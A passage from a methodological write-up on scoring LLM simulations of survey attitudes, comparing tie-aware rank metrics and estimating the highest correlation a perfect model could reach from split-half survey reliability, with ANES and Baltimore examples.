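| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Model 1 gets one of the 15 pairs wrong, E and F. Model 2 gets six wrong, because it ranks A, B, C and D in order when they are tied. The most common version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties gives the models nearly equal scores, 0.78 and 0.77. The basic version scores Model 2 higher, at 0.60 to Model 1's 0.47. Spearman separates them better, with 0.92 for Model 1 and 0.85 for Model 2, but the gap is still small for such different error counts.

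Their alternative is *pairwise accuracy with ties*:

(pairs in the right order + pairs correctly tied) / all pairs.

Model 1 scores 14/15, or 0.93, and Model 2 scores 9/15, or 0.60. The measure is always defined. In fairness to models that produce long decimals, differences below a threshold also count as ties, and the threshold is chosen to give each model its best score. Such thresholds don't always carry over to new data.

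A researcher could treat Democrats' nearly equal ratings of Hispanic people, White people and the Democratic Party as ties and stop penalising models for ordering them differently. Gao and colleagues point out that ties may be less trustworthy on coarse scales, because two people who both choose "agree" out of five options may not agree equally strongly. Pairwise accuracy should also be compared with a trivial baseline. On English-to-German translation, calling every pair a tie scores 0.534, and the best metric scored only 0.605.

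### How high a perfect model could score

Interpreting a score also requires knowing the highest score a model could realistically reach. Survey averages contain sampling error, so even a model that reproduced a community's true attitudes exactly would not match the averages perfectly.

To estimate the ceiling, a researcher splits the respondents at random into two halves, ranks the targets or communities in each half, and correlates the two rankings. Repeating this with many splits and averaging gives a figure r. Since each half has only half the respondents, r understates the reliability of the full survey, which is roughly

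R = 2r / (1 + r).

A perfect model has no sampling error of its own, so its expected correlation with the full survey is about √R. (Both formulas strictly apply to Pearson correlation, but they are a fair guide for ranks.)

In the Baltimore survey, the gaps between conservatives and liberals gave an r of only 0.35, which implies a reliability of about 0.52 and a ceiling of about 0.72 on the correlation any model could achieve. GPT-4.1 scored 0.08. Sampling error in the survey lowers the ceiling, but it probably doesn't fully explain a score that low. With only 22 questions, chance could account for a good part of the rest of the shortfall.

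For the Democrats' ranking of 30 targets, the ceiling on the correlation is close to 1. If individual ratings vary by about 25 degrees, the average of 1,000 respondents is accurate to within a degree or so, while the 30 averages range from 18 to 81. Noise in the ANES ratings therefore can't explain a score as low as 0.16.

The ceiling would matter much more if somebody surveyed the 20 communities directly. Assuming the same variation between people, and communities that differ as much as the liberal-share formula implies, it would be roughly:

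| Gap between the parties on the target | 50 respondents per community | 200 respondents per community |
|---|---|---|
| 29 degrees (typical) | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 6 degrees (such as White people) | 0.40 | 0.66 |

A model that scored 0.4 on attitudes toward White people could be perfect or mediocre, depending on the size of the survey. Averaging that score with the one for Trump, where the highest achievable correlation is near 1, hides the difference.

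The same idea works for measures other than rankings. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* measures how much the correlations between simulated answers differ from those between real answers, and calculates the same error for a second sample of real people. On one survey, Qwen with simple personas had an error of 1.65 after correction for each party's real answers. The second human sample had an error of 1.10, so an error of zero was not a realistic goal for the simulation.

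Individuals are even less predictable. When people answered the same survey again ten days later, 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. Many of these changes cancel out in a community's average, so they mainly limit how well individuals' answers can be predicted.

Comparing two halves of a survey detects only random error. Both halves of the ANES sample come from the same online panels, so if the Democrats on those panels are warmer toward Biden than other Democrats are, both halves will be wrong in the same way. A second survey that recruits people differently would be a better check.
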